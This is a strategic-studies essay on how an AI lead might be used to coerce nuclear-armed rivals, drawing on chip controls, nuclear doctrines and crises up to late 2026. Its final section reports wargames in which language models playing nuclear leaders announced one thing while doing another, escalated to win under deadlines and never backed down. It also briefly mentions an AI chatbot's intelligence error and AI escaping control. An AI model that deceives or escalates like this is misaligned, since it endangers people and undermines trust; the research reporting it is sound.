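The leading state can also act by refusing to supply something. The United States has done this to China since October 2022, when it began restricting sales of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. The restrictions take effect whether or not China cooperates, so Washington avoids most of the difficulties of compellence. It does not have to set a deadline or convince Beijing that it will keep a promise to stop, and no Chinese leader has to yield in public.

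Chinese companies have looked for ways round the controls, and Washington has tightened the rules in response. In November 2023 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began requiring licences for chips sold to Chinese-owned firms in other countries, a rule it restated in May 2026, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*. Companies could still rent computing power from data centres they didn't own. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) describes how Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting chips to China, supplied Chinese customers from data centres in Malaysia and elsewhere in South-East Asia.

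A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to stop companies from using remote computing in third countries to get round existing controls (BIS, 2026). Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world if they know the chips will go to a data centre providing "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or another country under an American arms embargo (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). The threshold is equivalent to roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a model from 2022. Data centres already serving such customers have 90 days to get a licence. Most sales of these chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand now also need a licence.

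China's foreign ministry immediately called the rule "typical economic coercion", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026), although Washington had named nothing that China could do to have it lifted. By Schelling's definition the rule is closer to brute force than to coercion, since it is meant to work whatever Beijing decides. The commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on the day the rule took effect, and Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026) reported warm words but no settlement on chips. Five days later China extended the suspension of its own ban on selling certain minerals to the United States,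 according to Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items* (2026). So far China has accepted the new rule with protests but no escalation, much as the theory predicts.

Chip controls still need the cooperation of others, if not of China. They depend on Nvidia, on cloud companies that may not know who their real customers are, and on allies such as the Netherlands and Japan, which American senators want to compel to match the restrictions on Chinese chipmakers. Unlike a captured hill, a refusal to sell has to be kept up every day, and Washington has not always done so. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (January 2026) made it easier to get permission to sell some chips to China. Denial also gives China time and a reason to make its own chips.

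### Sabotage and missile shields

Sabotaging a rival's AI facilities is another act that needs no consent. A second essay in War on the Rocks argues that the fait accompli describes how most states behave in cyberspace better than coercion theory does, though imperfectly. States there mostly take data or gain access without demanding anything. A government that wants to avoid a crisis might find covert sabotage easier to overlook than a public attack, because it can call the damage an accident. But the acting state gains nothing it can hold. The rival repairs the damage and improves its defenses, so sabotage only delays the rival and has to be repeated, and each attempt gives the rival another occasion to hit back.

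A state can also build missile defences on its own territory or in orbit without asking anyone, but this fits the pattern badly because building them is slow. A fait accompli works best when the other side learns of it too late to stop it, whereas American officials discovered the Soviet missiles in Cuba before all of them were ready to fire. The estimate for Golden Dome suggests that a large shield would give the rival years of warning. It would also threaten the rival's ability to retaliate, which is far from a grey area.

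### What only the target can supply

Much of what an AI leader would want from a rival requires the rival's cooperation, so the leader could not take it by acting first. It might want inspectors in the rival's data centres, an honest account of what the rival's models can do, or a promise not to let AI control nuclear weapons. Spies could find some of the information, but they could not bind the rival to anything, and the leader would not know what they had missed.

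In June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed the Osirak reactor near Baghdad, which Israel feared would produce material for a bomb. Iraq could not reverse the attack and did not retaliate, but it moved its nuclear work into a secret programme with far more money and staff. The scholar Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer has argued that the raid turned a hesitant effort into a determined one. Outsiders learned the size of the programme only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991 and had to admit inspectors. A nuclear-armed rival would be much harder to defeat in that way.

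Acting alone can also make later agreement harder. Beijing complained that the November rule went against understandings between the two presidents. Whether or not that complaint was fair, a government that has seen its rival change the terms unilaterally has less reason to make concessions in return for the rival's next promise. A state that leads in AI and plans to ask for inspections in two years might therefore want to be cautious about acting alone now.

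If the leader acts first, it still has to guess how much the rival cares, and it has to guess sooner. A state that makes a private demand and meets an angry refusal has learned something about its rival's limits and can still drop the subject. Pakistan's generals learned what India would fight for after their soldiers were already on the mountains, when the only ways out were a wider war or a public retreat.

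## Which demands bring nuclear use closer

Demands are most likely to provoke nuclear threats or use when they endanger a rival's regime, its core territory or its ability to retaliate. Governments publish some of their limits, so a state that leads in AI can learn something about a rival's before it acts. Russia, North Korea and Pakistan have each indicated that they might use nuclear weapons first to protect at least one of these interests, while China has promised never to use them first. These declarations are an imperfect guide to behaviour, because a state may exaggerate its readiness to use nuclear weapons to frighten others, or play it down to reassure them.

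### What the four have declared

President Putin approved Russia's current nuclear doctrine on 19 November 2024, the day Ukraine first fired American ATACMS missiles into Russia. Russia now reserves the right to answer a conventional attack with nuclear weapons if the attack creates a "critical threat" to the sovereignty or territorial integrity of Russia or Belarus, according to the Foreign Ministry's official English text, *Fundamentals of State Policy of the Russian Federation on Nuclear Deterrence* (2024). The 2020 version required a threat to "the very existence of the state", according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Revises Nuclear Use Doctrine*.

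Another of Russia's conditions, which appeared in similar words in the 2020 version, comes closer to what an AI leader might do. It covers any action against state or military infrastructure whose loss would disrupt Russia's nuclear response. A cyberattack on a command network could qualify, since the action need not involve explosives. Russia also lists uncertainty about the scale, time and place of nuclear use among its principles of deterrence, so the vagueness is deliberate. According to *Russia Changes Its Nuclear Doctrine*, from the Polish Institute of International Affairs, Moscow changed its doctrine to try to frighten NATO states out of supporting Ukraine, and the new wording did not make nuclear use in that war more likely.

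*China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025), a white paper from China's State Council Information Office, repeats China's promise not to use nuclear weapons first "at any time and under any circumstances". Taken literally, this promise rules out a nuclear response even to an attempt to overthrow the Communist Party, unless the attacker had used nuclear weapons first. But China also says it is improving its early warning and rapid response. It counts AI and missile defence among the things upsetting the balance between attack and defence, and it condemns America's Golden Dome by name.

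The Arms Control Association's *China Signals Continuity in Nuclear Policy Paper* (2025) describes the white paper as the most definitive statement of Chinese nuclear policy in some 20 years, though the white paper gives little of the reasoning behind China's large nuclear build-up. Nothing physically prevents China from breaking its promise not to use nuclear weapons first. Chinese strategists have also debated whether the promise would still bind China if an enemy destroyed its nuclear missiles with conventional weapons.

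North Korea passed its current nuclear law in September 2022. CSIS's *North Korea States It Will Never Give Up Nuclear Weapons* lists its five conditions for nuclear use. Three concern attacks that have happened or seem imminent: an attack with weapons of mass destruction, a strike of any kind on the leadership or nuclear command, and a deadly strike on important strategic targets. The fourth is a military need to stop a war from spreading or to seize the initiative, and the fifth is a catastrophic crisis for the state and its people. Under the law, if an attack endangers the command system, a nuclear strike "shall be launched automatically and immediately" (Davenport 2022, *North Korea Passes Nuclear Law*).

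North Korea has since gone further, amending its constitution in March 2026 and publishing a text in November that gives Kim Jong Un more authority over the nuclear forces (Cole 2026, *North Korea drops new constitution*). In *North Korea's Nuclear Doctrine*, Han (2026) thinks the changes rule out traditional negotiations on disarmament. Han estimates that North Korea has 60 to 100 nuclear weapons, more than the few dozen that other estimates suggest, and can produce 7 to 18 more a year.

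Pakistan has never published an official nuclear doctrine. *Pakistan’s Nuclear Use Doctrine* (Tasleem, 2016) explains that its officials prefer ambiguity because an enemy who knew the thresholds could operate just below them. Much of what outsiders know comes from Khalid Kidwai, a retired general who advises the body that controls the weapons. *Pakistan nuclear weapons, 2025* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025) quotes him as saying in 2024, "Pakistan does not have a No First Use policy."

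Kidwai was more specific in 2002, when he told two Italian researchers that Pakistan might use nuclear weapons if India conquered a large part of its territory, destroyed a large part of its army or air force, strangled its economy or destabilised it from within. He was talking about India, but a state with an AI lead might create something close to the last two conditions through economic pressure, cyberattacks and propaganda.

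### Using weapons before losing them

A state that expects to lose its nuclear weapons has a reason to use them first, although the reason is weaker than it sounds. Suppose again that the target rates the harm from nuclear war at 1,000 and the harm from being disarmed and overthrown at 500. Launching everything would be worse than losing, even if defeat were certain. But the target could fire one weapon at a military base to frighten the attacker into stopping. If this had a one-in-five chance of causing full nuclear war and otherwise worked, the expected harm would be 200. The target should prefer it to waiting once it thinks the chance of being disarmed and overthrown is above 40 per cent. For a dictator who expects to be killed and thinks being overthrown is as bad as nuclear war, the threshold would be only 20 per cent.

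A frightened government would probably take less drastic precautions first, such as spreading its launchers out, fitting the warheads to the missiles or authorizing more officers to fire. These steps also make it easier to fire a weapon by mistake or without permission.

In 2013 Samar Mubarik Mund, a former head of Pakistan's weapons complex, said that Pakistan stored each warhead in three or four parts at different places and assembled it only when about to launch. This is safe in peacetime, but a government facing a fast attacker would have to start assembling warheads early. Pakistan has also built the Nasr missile to stop a sudden Indian ground offensive. Its range is only about 70 kilometres, so troops would have to take it close to the front. Tasleem thought such weapons might require Pakistan to delegate control of warheads to field commanders, who could then face a choice between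 firing and being overrun.

Kim has a harder version of this problem because he trusts few of his generals. 38 North's *Through a Glass, A Little Less Darkly* (2022) compares several ways to keep the arsenal usable if an enemy kills him. He could name a successor, which might create a rival. He could let officers fire if they lose contact with him, which raises the risk of an accidental launch. Or he could prepare an order in advance for them to carry out. The 2022 law comes closest to the prepared order, which leaves him in sole control while he lives. But it also gives an enemy a strong incentive to kill him before he can send the order. If he doubts that the order would get through, he has more reason to use his weapons early.

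North Korea's communications are a dangerous target for a state with an AI lead, even when its demand is modest. If that state shut down North Korea's networks to win a trade concession, Kim might be unable to tell the shutdown from the start of an attempt to kill him.

### Hitting nuclear forces by accident

A state can also threaten its rival's arsenal without meaning to. The political scientist Barry Posen argued in the 1980s that a conventional war in Europe might lead NATO to do this. NATO would have sent submarines north to protect its Atlantic shipping from the Soviet fleet, and they would have operated near the Soviet submarines that carried nuclear missiles. Moscow would have watched its means of retaliation disappear without knowing whether NATO intended it. Posen called this danger inadvertent escalation and attributed it to armed forces' preference for attacking, the confusion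 of war, and each side's tendency to read the other's precautions as threats.

Caitlin Talmadge, another American political scientist, applied the argument to a war over Taiwan in 2017. The United States would want to destroy the conventional missiles that threatened its ships and bases, along with their supporting radars and command networks. China's nuclear forces depend on some of the same bases and networks, and Talmadge judged that the campaign would put much but not all of the Chinese nuclear arsenal at risk. She worried more about how Chinese leaders would interpret the campaign. A government losing a conventional war and many of its nuclear weapons might conclude that its enemy had aims beyond Taiwan.

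An AI lead would probably make this worse. In *An AI-Driven Second Nuclear Age* (2026), the Yale strategist Paul Bracken describes AI that combines phone data, satellite images and drone video to follow targets that survive by moving, including submarines, missile launchers and groups of leaders. A system that can find China's mobile conventional missiles can probably find many of its nuclear ones. The state with the AI lead might use the system only against conventional missiles, but every success would show Beijing that it could also be used against nuclear ones.

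Bad intelligence could also start a confrontation. In spring 2026, an analyst at US Special Operations Command used an AI chatbot to prepare a report that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. American forces were preparing to intercept the ship when officials discovered that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo. CNN revealed the episode, which Biddle (2026) recounts in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War — and No One Seems to Care*. One of CNN's anonymous sources said the report had "almost started a war", according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026).

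Biddle treats this as nearly causing human extinction, which seems exaggerated. Boarding one merchant ship would not have threatened China's arsenal, and both governments would have had many chances to stop before anyone considered using nuclear weapons. The incident is better evidence of how an AI system's mistake can lead to a military operation. A similar mistake about the movements of Chinese missile submarines would be more dangerous, especially in a crisis that a demand had already started.

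### Red lines that others have crossed

Ukraine has arguably met some of the conditions under which Russia's doctrine allows nuclear use. Russia annexed Ukraine's Kherson region in September 2022, and Ukraine recaptured the regional capital six weeks later. In August 2024 Ukrainian troops invaded Kursk, which is internationally recognized as Russian territory, and held part of the region for months. Ukraine has also sent hundreds of drones across the border in a single night, and Russia lists a mass drone attack as a possible reason for nuclear use. Russia responded with conventional weapons each time. Still, William Burns, then the director of the CIA, later said there had been a genuine risk of Russia using tactical nuclear weapons in the autumn of 2022, when its army was retreating.

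On 1 June 2025, Ukraine attacked part of Russia's nuclear force. Its agents had hidden 117 small drones in trucks and parked the trucks near several airbases, one more than 4,000 kilometres from Ukraine. Kyiv claimed to have hit 41 aircraft, while American officials estimated that about 20 were hit, of which about ten were destroyed. The aircraft hit included Tu-95 bombers, which can carry nuclear cruise missiles. Russia replied five days later with a large missile and drone attack on Ukrainian cities.

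Russia had good reasons not to treat this as an attack on its deterrent. Bombers carry only a small part of its strategic warheads, and Ukraine had not attacked the missiles in silos, on trucks or in submarines. Russia had also been using these bombers to fire conventional missiles at Ukraine, so Ukraine had an obvious reason to destroy them. Ukraine could not have followed the raid with a disarming strike. If an AI leader destroyed the same ten bombers to enforce a demand, Moscow would have to consider whether its submarines would be attacked next.

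India and Pakistan offer a second test. On 22 April 2025 gunmen killed 26 people at Pahalgam, in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan and suspended the treaty under which the two countries share the rivers of the Indus basin. Pakistan said it would treat any attempt to stop or divert its water as an act of war. The suspension came close to Kidwai's condition about strangling the economy, but India lacked the dams to hold back much of the water, so any harm to Pakistan's harvests was far off.

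India then fired missiles into Pakistan on 7 May, and by 10 May it was striking airbases deep inside the country. Kristensen and colleagues identify the damaged bases from repair contracts Pakistan later issued. One was Sargodha, which once had a nuclear role and lies beside the Kirana Hills, where Pakistan may handle weapons underground. Residents filmed at least one explosion in the hills. An Indian air marshal denied targeting the hills and said his service did not know what was there.

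In the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), Daryl Kimball writes that India attacked infrastructure linked to nuclear weapons. The evidence supports the more cautious claim that India struck airfields that may have nuclear roles, and that the explosion in the hills may have been unintentional. If so, the explosion is an example of what Posen feared, although the result was mild. On 10 May, Pakistan reportedly called a meeting of the authority that controls its nuclear weapons, but its defence minister then denied that it had taken place. The two countries agreed a ceasefire the same day.

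Pakistanis don't conclude from this that India can safely repeat its air strikes. Kazmi's *Denying Space for War in South Asia* (2026) argues that Pakistan's arsenal prevented a general war without anyone having to make nuclear threats, and warns against taking the lack of threats to mean there was no danger. Kristensen and colleagues cite a study by Christopher Clary that also found that nuclear weapons heavily influenced both sides. India sent no army across the border, and its four days of air strikes came nowhere near Kidwai's threshold, the loss of a large part of Pakistan.

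These cases suggest that the real thresholds for nuclear use are higher than the published ones, and that a nuclear power can lose some nuclear-capable forces or a strip of territory without using nuclear weapons. They offer less reassurance about a state with an AI lead. Ukraine and India were not trying to overthrow their enemies' governments and could not destroy their enemies' whole arsenals, and their enemies knew this. A very large AI lead could leave an enemy unsure that its arsenal would survive, and make it harder for that enemy to believe that the leading state did not intend to overthrow its government.

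### Why "stop your AI programme" can mean "disarm"

A nuclear-armed state could reasonably see a demand to halt its AI programme, while the leader continues its own, as a demand for gradual disarmament. If AI can help one state find submarines and build cheap interceptors, it can help another hide its submarines and get past the interceptors. A target that stopped its AI work would therefore give up its best means of repairing its deterrent.

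Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, assume without arguing for it that superintelligence would let the first state to build it get around nuclear deterrence. Like Hendrycks and colleagues, they think a nuclear-armed rival might therefore attack the project, unless the rival doesn't realise what superintelligence means, the leader keeps the project secret, or the rival expects to win the race. A demand that the rival halt its own programme would remove at least the first and third of these exceptions, because it would show how much importance the leader attached to the technology and require the rival to give up its chance of winning.

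The effect on the target's critical risk can be large. Suppose an AI programme is worth 30 to the target as an ordinary industry, and halting it would also raise the chance that the leader could one day disarm and overthrow the target, a loss of 500. Nuclear war is still a loss of 1,000.

| How much the target thinks a halt raises the chance of being disarmed and overthrown | Target's loss from yielding | Target's critical risk |
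|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 30 | 3% |
| By 2 percentage points | 40 | 4% |
| By 10 percentage points | 80 | 8% |
| By 20 percentage points | 130 | 13% |

In the third row, the leader would have to value the halt at about 87, rather than the 10 in the original example, to be equally willing to risk war.

These figures depend on what the target believes, which may be wrong. Fearon, Winter-Levy and Lalwani all doubt that AI could make a disarming strike reliable, and the leader's own generals might agree, but that would help only if the target agreed too. Chinese officials can read Aschenbrenner's prediction that whoever has superintelligence will have complete dominance, and Amodei's hope that democracies could use AI to secure an "eternal 1991". The leader can deny any such plan, but it may not know what its next model will be able to do, and it cannot show the target that a capability does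 not exist. Arms control used to give Washington and Moscow a little reassurance of this kind, but New START, their last treaty limiting strategic weapons, expired in February 2026 without a successor (Perry World House 2026).

China has the most to fear from a demand to stop developing advanced AI, because its own AI industry gives it a real chance of keeping its deterrent effective. Russia has little advanced AI to give up, so it would lose less by agreeing, though it would have just as much reason to fear the leader's systems.

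China's mild response to American chip controls is some evidence that Beijing does not yet think in these terms. Chinese leaders may doubt that the next American systems could disarm them, or they may expect to catch up despite the controls. Either belief could change quickly, for example if the US Navy showed it could track every Chinese missile submarine.

China would be unlikely to use nuclear weapons at once, even if it saw the demand as a matter of survival. It has promised not to use them first, and it could refuse the demand. The danger would rise if the leader tried to enforce it. Missile strikes on data centres would hit the Chinese mainland, and a cyberattack on the power grid might also disable radars or military communications. China would then have to decide, perhaps within minutes, whether the attack was aimed at its AI or its nuclear forces. If the leader had boasted that it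 could find submarines, hoping to make its demand more persuasive, China would have a reason to assume that its nuclear forces were the target.

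## Whether time helps the AI leader: deadlines, delay and a changing lead

A target can stall an unwelcome demand by asking what exactly the AI leader wants, proposing talks, or accepting the principle and arguing about the details. Stalling is much safer than putting its nuclear forces on alert, but whether it works depends on which side gains from delay.

### Why targets stall

Even a target that expects to give way eventually has reason to delay. Suppose what the leader wants is worth 10 units to the target, spread evenly over the next 20 months. Each month of talks lets the target keep 0.5 units, and it loses nothing by delaying as long as the leader does nothing. Without a deadline, the target has the same reason to wait every month, and after 20 months it has kept all 10 units without ever refusing.

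A deadline helps only if the target expects the leader to act on it. Suppose the target would lose 10 by yielding, the leader threatens harm worth 25 from a certain date, and nobody expects a war. The target should yield if it puts the chance of the leader acting above 40 per cent, since 40 per cent of 25 is 10. At 60 per cent, it will comply. If it has seen the leader let an earlier deadline pass and now puts the chance at 30 per cent, it will refuse the same demand under the same threat.

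So a deadline also tests the resolve of the state that sets it. When the day comes, the leader must accept the consequences of carrying out a threat that has already failed to win the concession. A short extension will usually look less harmful, especially if the target has just offered to talk.

### Trump's deadlines to Russia

On 14 July 2025, President Trump gave Russia 50 days to agree to a ceasefire in Ukraine and threatened tariffs of about 100 per cent on countries that traded with Russia if it refused. He also announced that NATO countries would buy American weapons for Ukraine, including Patriot air defence systems.

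A target that is given a deadline knows how long it is safe. According to Michigan Public's *Trump touts weapon sales to NATO for Ukraine* (2025), Moscow's main share index jumped after the news that Trump would hold off new sanctions for at least 50 days. Several Russian nationalists said the army now had a date by which to win on the battlefield. Solomiia Bobrovska, a Ukrainian member of parliament, feared that Russia would use the time to seize land before any negotiations began.

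Two weeks later, on 29 July, Trump brought the deadline forward to 8 August, giving Russia "ten days from today". The Washington Times (2025) quoted him adding, about the tariffs, that "it may or may not affect them". He was probably being honest, but it was strange to express doubt about his own threat.

Dmitry Medvedev, a former Russian president and now deputy head of the country's Security Council, had already written on X that each new ultimatum was a step towards war with the United States. On 1 August Trump replied that he had ordered two nuclear submarines to "the appropriate regions" in case Medvedev meant it. He did not say whether they carried nuclear missiles or only ran on nuclear power. According to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Trump deploys two nuclear submarines* (2025), the US Navy and the Pentagon would not comment on whether any submarine had moved. American missile submarines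 on patrol could already hit Russia, so the announcement added little to the danger Moscow faced. Trump also tied it to Medvedev's words rather than to the ceasefire. The Kremlin's spokesman said that Russia had taken note of Trump's statements and would continue its campaign.

On 6 August Trump's envoy Steve Witkoff met Vladimir Putin in Moscow for three hours. The same day Trump carried out part of his threat, two days early, against a third country. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Addresses Threats to the United States* (2025) announced an extra 25 per cent tariff on India for importing Russian oil, which would start on 27 August and bring the total to 50 per cent. India said it would keep buying the oil. Axios' *Trump heralds "great progress" with Russia, but imposes first penalties for invasion* (2025) noted that Trump did not say whether China, Russia's other main customer,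 would face the same penalty. Tariffs on China would have hurt Russia far more, but they would also have hurt the United States.

On 8 August the Treasury announced no new sanctions. According to the Washington Examiner's *Trump's Russia sanction deadline comes and goes with a whimper*, Trump announced instead that he would meet Putin in Alaska. Putin lost nothing by agreeing to meet, and the meeting gave Trump a reason not to act.

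Trump and Putin met at an air base in Anchorage on 15 August. Trump had warned of "severe consequences" if Russia did not accept a ceasefire, and after three hours of talks it had not. *Trump moves away from Ukraine war ceasefire demand and seeks peace deal* (Tandon, 2025) reports that Trump told an interviewer he didn't have to think about the consequences now. The next day he dropped the demand for a ceasefire and called for a full peace agreement, as Putin had wanted. The Polish Institute of International Affairs (PISM) judged in *After the Alaska Meeting* (2025) that Russia had gained time and a postponement of further American restrictions. Washington did sanction Russia's two largest oil companies in October, more than two months after the deadline.

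For months afterwards, Russian officials insisted that the two presidents had agreed on peace terms at their Alaska meeting. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), Putin conceded in June 2026 that they had not.

A firmer deadline might have failed too. Fiona Hill, who advised Trump on Russia in his first term, said in the Associated Press's *Trump runs into the difficulty of Putin diplomacy* (2025) that Putin "doesn't want anything from him apart from Ukraine". Putin cared far more about the war than Trump did, and a tariff on India was an indirect way to hurt Putin. Still, changing the dates further weakened the threat. Russia did not have to invoke its nuclear weapons beyond a few posts by Medvedev.

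American negotiators have since tried a deadline that Trump cannot move. *Trump's envoys warn Russia that time is running out* (Zadorozhnyy, 2026) reports that Witkoff and Jared Kushner told both sides that the current talks might be their last realistic chance before the Democrats take control of Congress. Russia had backed out of talks planned for October. In November it met with Ukraine and the United States, for the first time since February according to *High Hurdles To Progress At New US-Ukraine-Russia Talks* (Gutterman). One person familiar with the negotiations thought Moscow was playing along. *Putin plans to continue war against Ukraine until at least spring 2027* (The New Voice of Ukraine, 2026) relays a New York Times report that Putin wants to keep fighting at least until the end of winter, and he still demands land in Donetsk and Luhansk that his army has failed to take. A believable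 deadline seems to have brought Russia back to talks, but Russia has stalled in those talks too.

An AI leader might be able to cite a similar date, such as the day its next system comes into service, and tell the target to agree before then. But the leader would be stronger after that day, so the target would have to ask what would stop the leader from demanding more.

### Fear of the next demand

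War usually harms both sides so much that some peaceful settlement would leave each better off. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why states sometimes fail to reach such a settlement. One of his answers was the commitment problem. Two governments may both prefer a bargain today but fail to make it because one cannot bind itself not to demand more once it is stronger.

Fearon's example is Finland. In the autumn of 1939 Stalin asked the Finns for islands and other border territory that he thought he needed to protect Leningrad, and offered land elsewhere in exchange. The Finns feared he would use his new positions to press for more. Even if Stalin wanted only what he had asked for, he had no way to prove it. Finland refused, the Soviet Union invaded, and in the peace of 1940 Finland lost more land than Stalin had first requested.

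The same fear can change the result of the nuclear contest. In the familiar case where war is worth −1,000 to each side and the concession is worth 10, the target's critical risk is 1 per cent. If the target expects that yielding will bring further demands worth 40, it loses 50 by yielding, and its critical risk rises to 5 per cent. If it sees a 50 per cent chance of those demands, its critical risk is 3 per cent.

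The leader's own critical risk depends on what it intends. If it plans to ask for the rest, the first concession is a step toward a gain worth 50 to it, and it should run nearly as much risk as the target. If it wants only the first concession, it will run a risk of only 1 per cent, while the target will run 5 per cent. The target's suspicion that the leader will ask for more therefore does the most harm to a leader that wants only the first concession.

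The 5 per cent figure assumes that refusing now would prevent the later demands. If the leader will make them anyway, the target saves only the original 10 by refusing, and its critical risk falls back to about 1 per cent. A government resists small demands most stubbornly when it thinks resistance will discourage later ones.

Sechser built on this idea in *Goliath's Curse* (2010), which tries to explain why powerful states' threats against weaker ones so often fail. A target gains more from a reputation for resisting when the challenger is better able to make new demands later. The challenger could offset this by asking for less or by paying for the concession, but it doesn't know how much the target cares about its reputation, so it is likely to offer too little. This may be one reason the stronger challengers in Sechser's data did worse than the weaker ones.

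A large AI lead would create a severe form of Goliath's curse. The leader might find new ways to apply pressure every few months, so the target could not even list the demands that might come next.

### A growing lead and a shrinking one

*War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), by the political scientist Robert Powell, argues that the commitment problem gets worse the faster power shifts. A side that gains strength slowly can compensate the other as it goes along. If the target expects its position to worsen by 2 units a year, the leader can offer something worth 2 units each year, and neither side has a reason to fight. If the target expects to lose 500 units within a year, the leader has nothing to offer that is worth that much and that it could not take back afterwards.

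Which side wants to hurry therefore depends on where the lead is going.

| | If both expect the lead to grow | If both expect the lead to shrink |
|---|---|---|
| Who wants to wait | The AI leader, whose demands will be easier to enforce later | The target, which will be harder to pressure later |
| Who wants to settle soon | The target, if it can trust the terms to last | The AI leader, which wants terms that outlive its advantage |
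| Who might be tempted to strike | The target, before it loses the power to resist | The AI leader, before it loses its lead |

A leader that expects its lead to grow has little need for a deadline, because delay hurts the target. The target then wants to settle, which gives it the weaker bargaining position. A leader that expects its lead to shrink may set a deadline and mean it, but then the leader is the side that wants to settle, and its bargaining position is weaker because the target knows that the leader will lose strength after the deadline passes.

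The bottom row of the table is about preventive attack, which means attacking now to avoid a worse position later. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, RAND researchers Burdette and Demelash (2025) examined how the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI) might tempt governments to do this. They concluded that the probability of war was low in absolute terms. They found that a state was more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from getting one. The final RAND version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reaches the same conclusion.

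The critical-risk arithmetic seems to point the other way. A leader that would lose 30 if its rival caught up should accept about a 3 per cent risk of nuclear war to prevent that, while the target in an earlier example, which saw a one-in-five chance of being overthrown, would accept 10 per cent. One way to reconcile the two is that the state with the monopoly would have better weapons to strike with and would know from experience what AGI could do. The state behind it would be guessing about a capability it had never seen, and would expect fierce retaliation.

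In his newsletter *Import AI 430*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2025) quotes the four factors that the RAND researchers think matter most in these judgments: the size and character of the expected shift in power, how well a preventive attack would work, what it would cost, and how inevitable conflict with the rival seems. The last includes the fear that the rival will make "excessive coercive demands" once it is stronger. An AI leader that makes several demands in a row would therefore strengthen one of the rival's motives for attacking it. Clark also infers that the national leaders who believe most strongly in powerful AI are the most likely to attack.

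Disbelief in superintelligence may help keep the peace, but probably not for long. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that policymakers without concrete evidence are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and that it is hard to imagine America or China going to war over a nuclear-armed rival's apparently harmless research. But China's 2025 white paper already lists AI among the things upsetting the military balance, and a leader that used its AI to force concessions would itself provide the missing evidence.

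*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) examines how the United States might make a preventive war less likely by persuading rivals that it would not use such an advantage to trample them. The paper suggests that even a modest increase in rivals' confidence might be enough to keep them from attacking. In the example above, lowering the target's estimate of its chance of being overthrown from 20 to 10 per cent would reduce the risk it was willing to run from 10 per cent to 5. Compellence makes this reassurance harder, because a leader that uses threats to win concessions gives its rivals reason to doubt its restraint.

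*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), by another RAND author, uses game theory and reaches a gloomier result. In its model, the United States and China would both grow fastest if they cooperated, but each does better by sabotaging the other, whatever the other does. Adding "wonder weapons" or the possibility of a pre-emptive strike makes the contest less stable. Cooperation becomes possible once the model includes dangers that threaten both countries, such as AI that escapes control. As with any model of this kind, the conclusions depend on the payoffs the author chose.

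### How large the lead is now

In late 2026 the strongest AI models are American, and the best Chinese models are some months behind. This lead is well short of the 12 to 24 months that Anthropic's *2028* paper describes as a goal.

It is too early to say whether the gap will widen. The American rule on remote access to advanced chips is only weeks old, and any effect on Chinese models will take months to appear. Meanwhile, Chinese companies can keep learning from the outputs of American models. But a lead of a few months could grow quickly if AI begins to speed up AI research. Comparing the models on sale also leaves out any that companies or governments have kept private.

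A lead measured in months is short compared with the time compellence takes. Trump's first deadline to Russia was 50 days, and the United States took nearly six months to remove its missiles from Turkey after both governments had agreed. A target could prolong talks over inspections for half a year and by then have roughly the abilities the leader had when it made the demand. The leader would have advanced too, so the target would still be behind. But the target would have matched the particular advantage that had frightened it, unless the leader had already turned that advantage into weapons.

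The uncertainty could also make both governments hurry, because each may think that time is against it. American officials may look at Chinese progress and conclude that their lead is about to vanish, while Chinese officials look at American chip controls and research and conclude that they are about to fall permanently behind. Both governments could wait if they were confident of the future.

The volume by Kreps and colleagues contains differing views on how to deal with this. Sarah Kreps thinks the most dangerous time is a long period of ambiguity before AGI, when governments must guess at one another's abilities, so a faster and more open race might be safer. Miles Brundage thinks speed is the danger, because it makes companies and countries cut corners. Karl Mueller stresses that a government may attack out of fear of a disarming strike even if no such strike is technically possible.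 Mueller's point matters most for an AI leader considering a demand, because the target will act on its own estimate of the lead.

A later RAND paper, *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), proposes that the United States stop treating the AI race as one it must win. Instead, it should make its AI industry harder to cripple and prepare to counter what rivals build, whichever country reaches AGI first. This policy would give Washington less reason to strike or to rush out an ultimatum while it was still ahead.

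### Language models under a deadline

Kenneth Payne of King's College London used language models to run experiments on nuclear deadlines, which can't be done with real governments. In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. One country has better technology but weaker conventional forces, and the other has a stronger army and a leader who tolerates risk. Each turn, both models simultaneously choose what to announce and what to do, and their actions need not match their announcements. Their options range from surrender to all-out nuclear attack. To imitate accidents, the program occasionally replaces a model's choice with a more violent one, and the other side isn't told it was an accident.

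Payne ran 21 games. Each pair of models met six times, and each model also played a copy of itself. Nine games were open-ended and twelve had a time limit. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games against other models but won six of its eight with a time limit. It did so by escalating further, and its median peak rose from 175 to 900 on Payne's numerical scale, which the models could not see. Claude Sonnet 4 won all six of its open-ended games against other models but only two of six with a time limit.

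No model in any game chose to accommodate its rival or withdraw, even when it was losing badly. At most, models reduced the violence. Threats produced counter-escalation more often than compliance.

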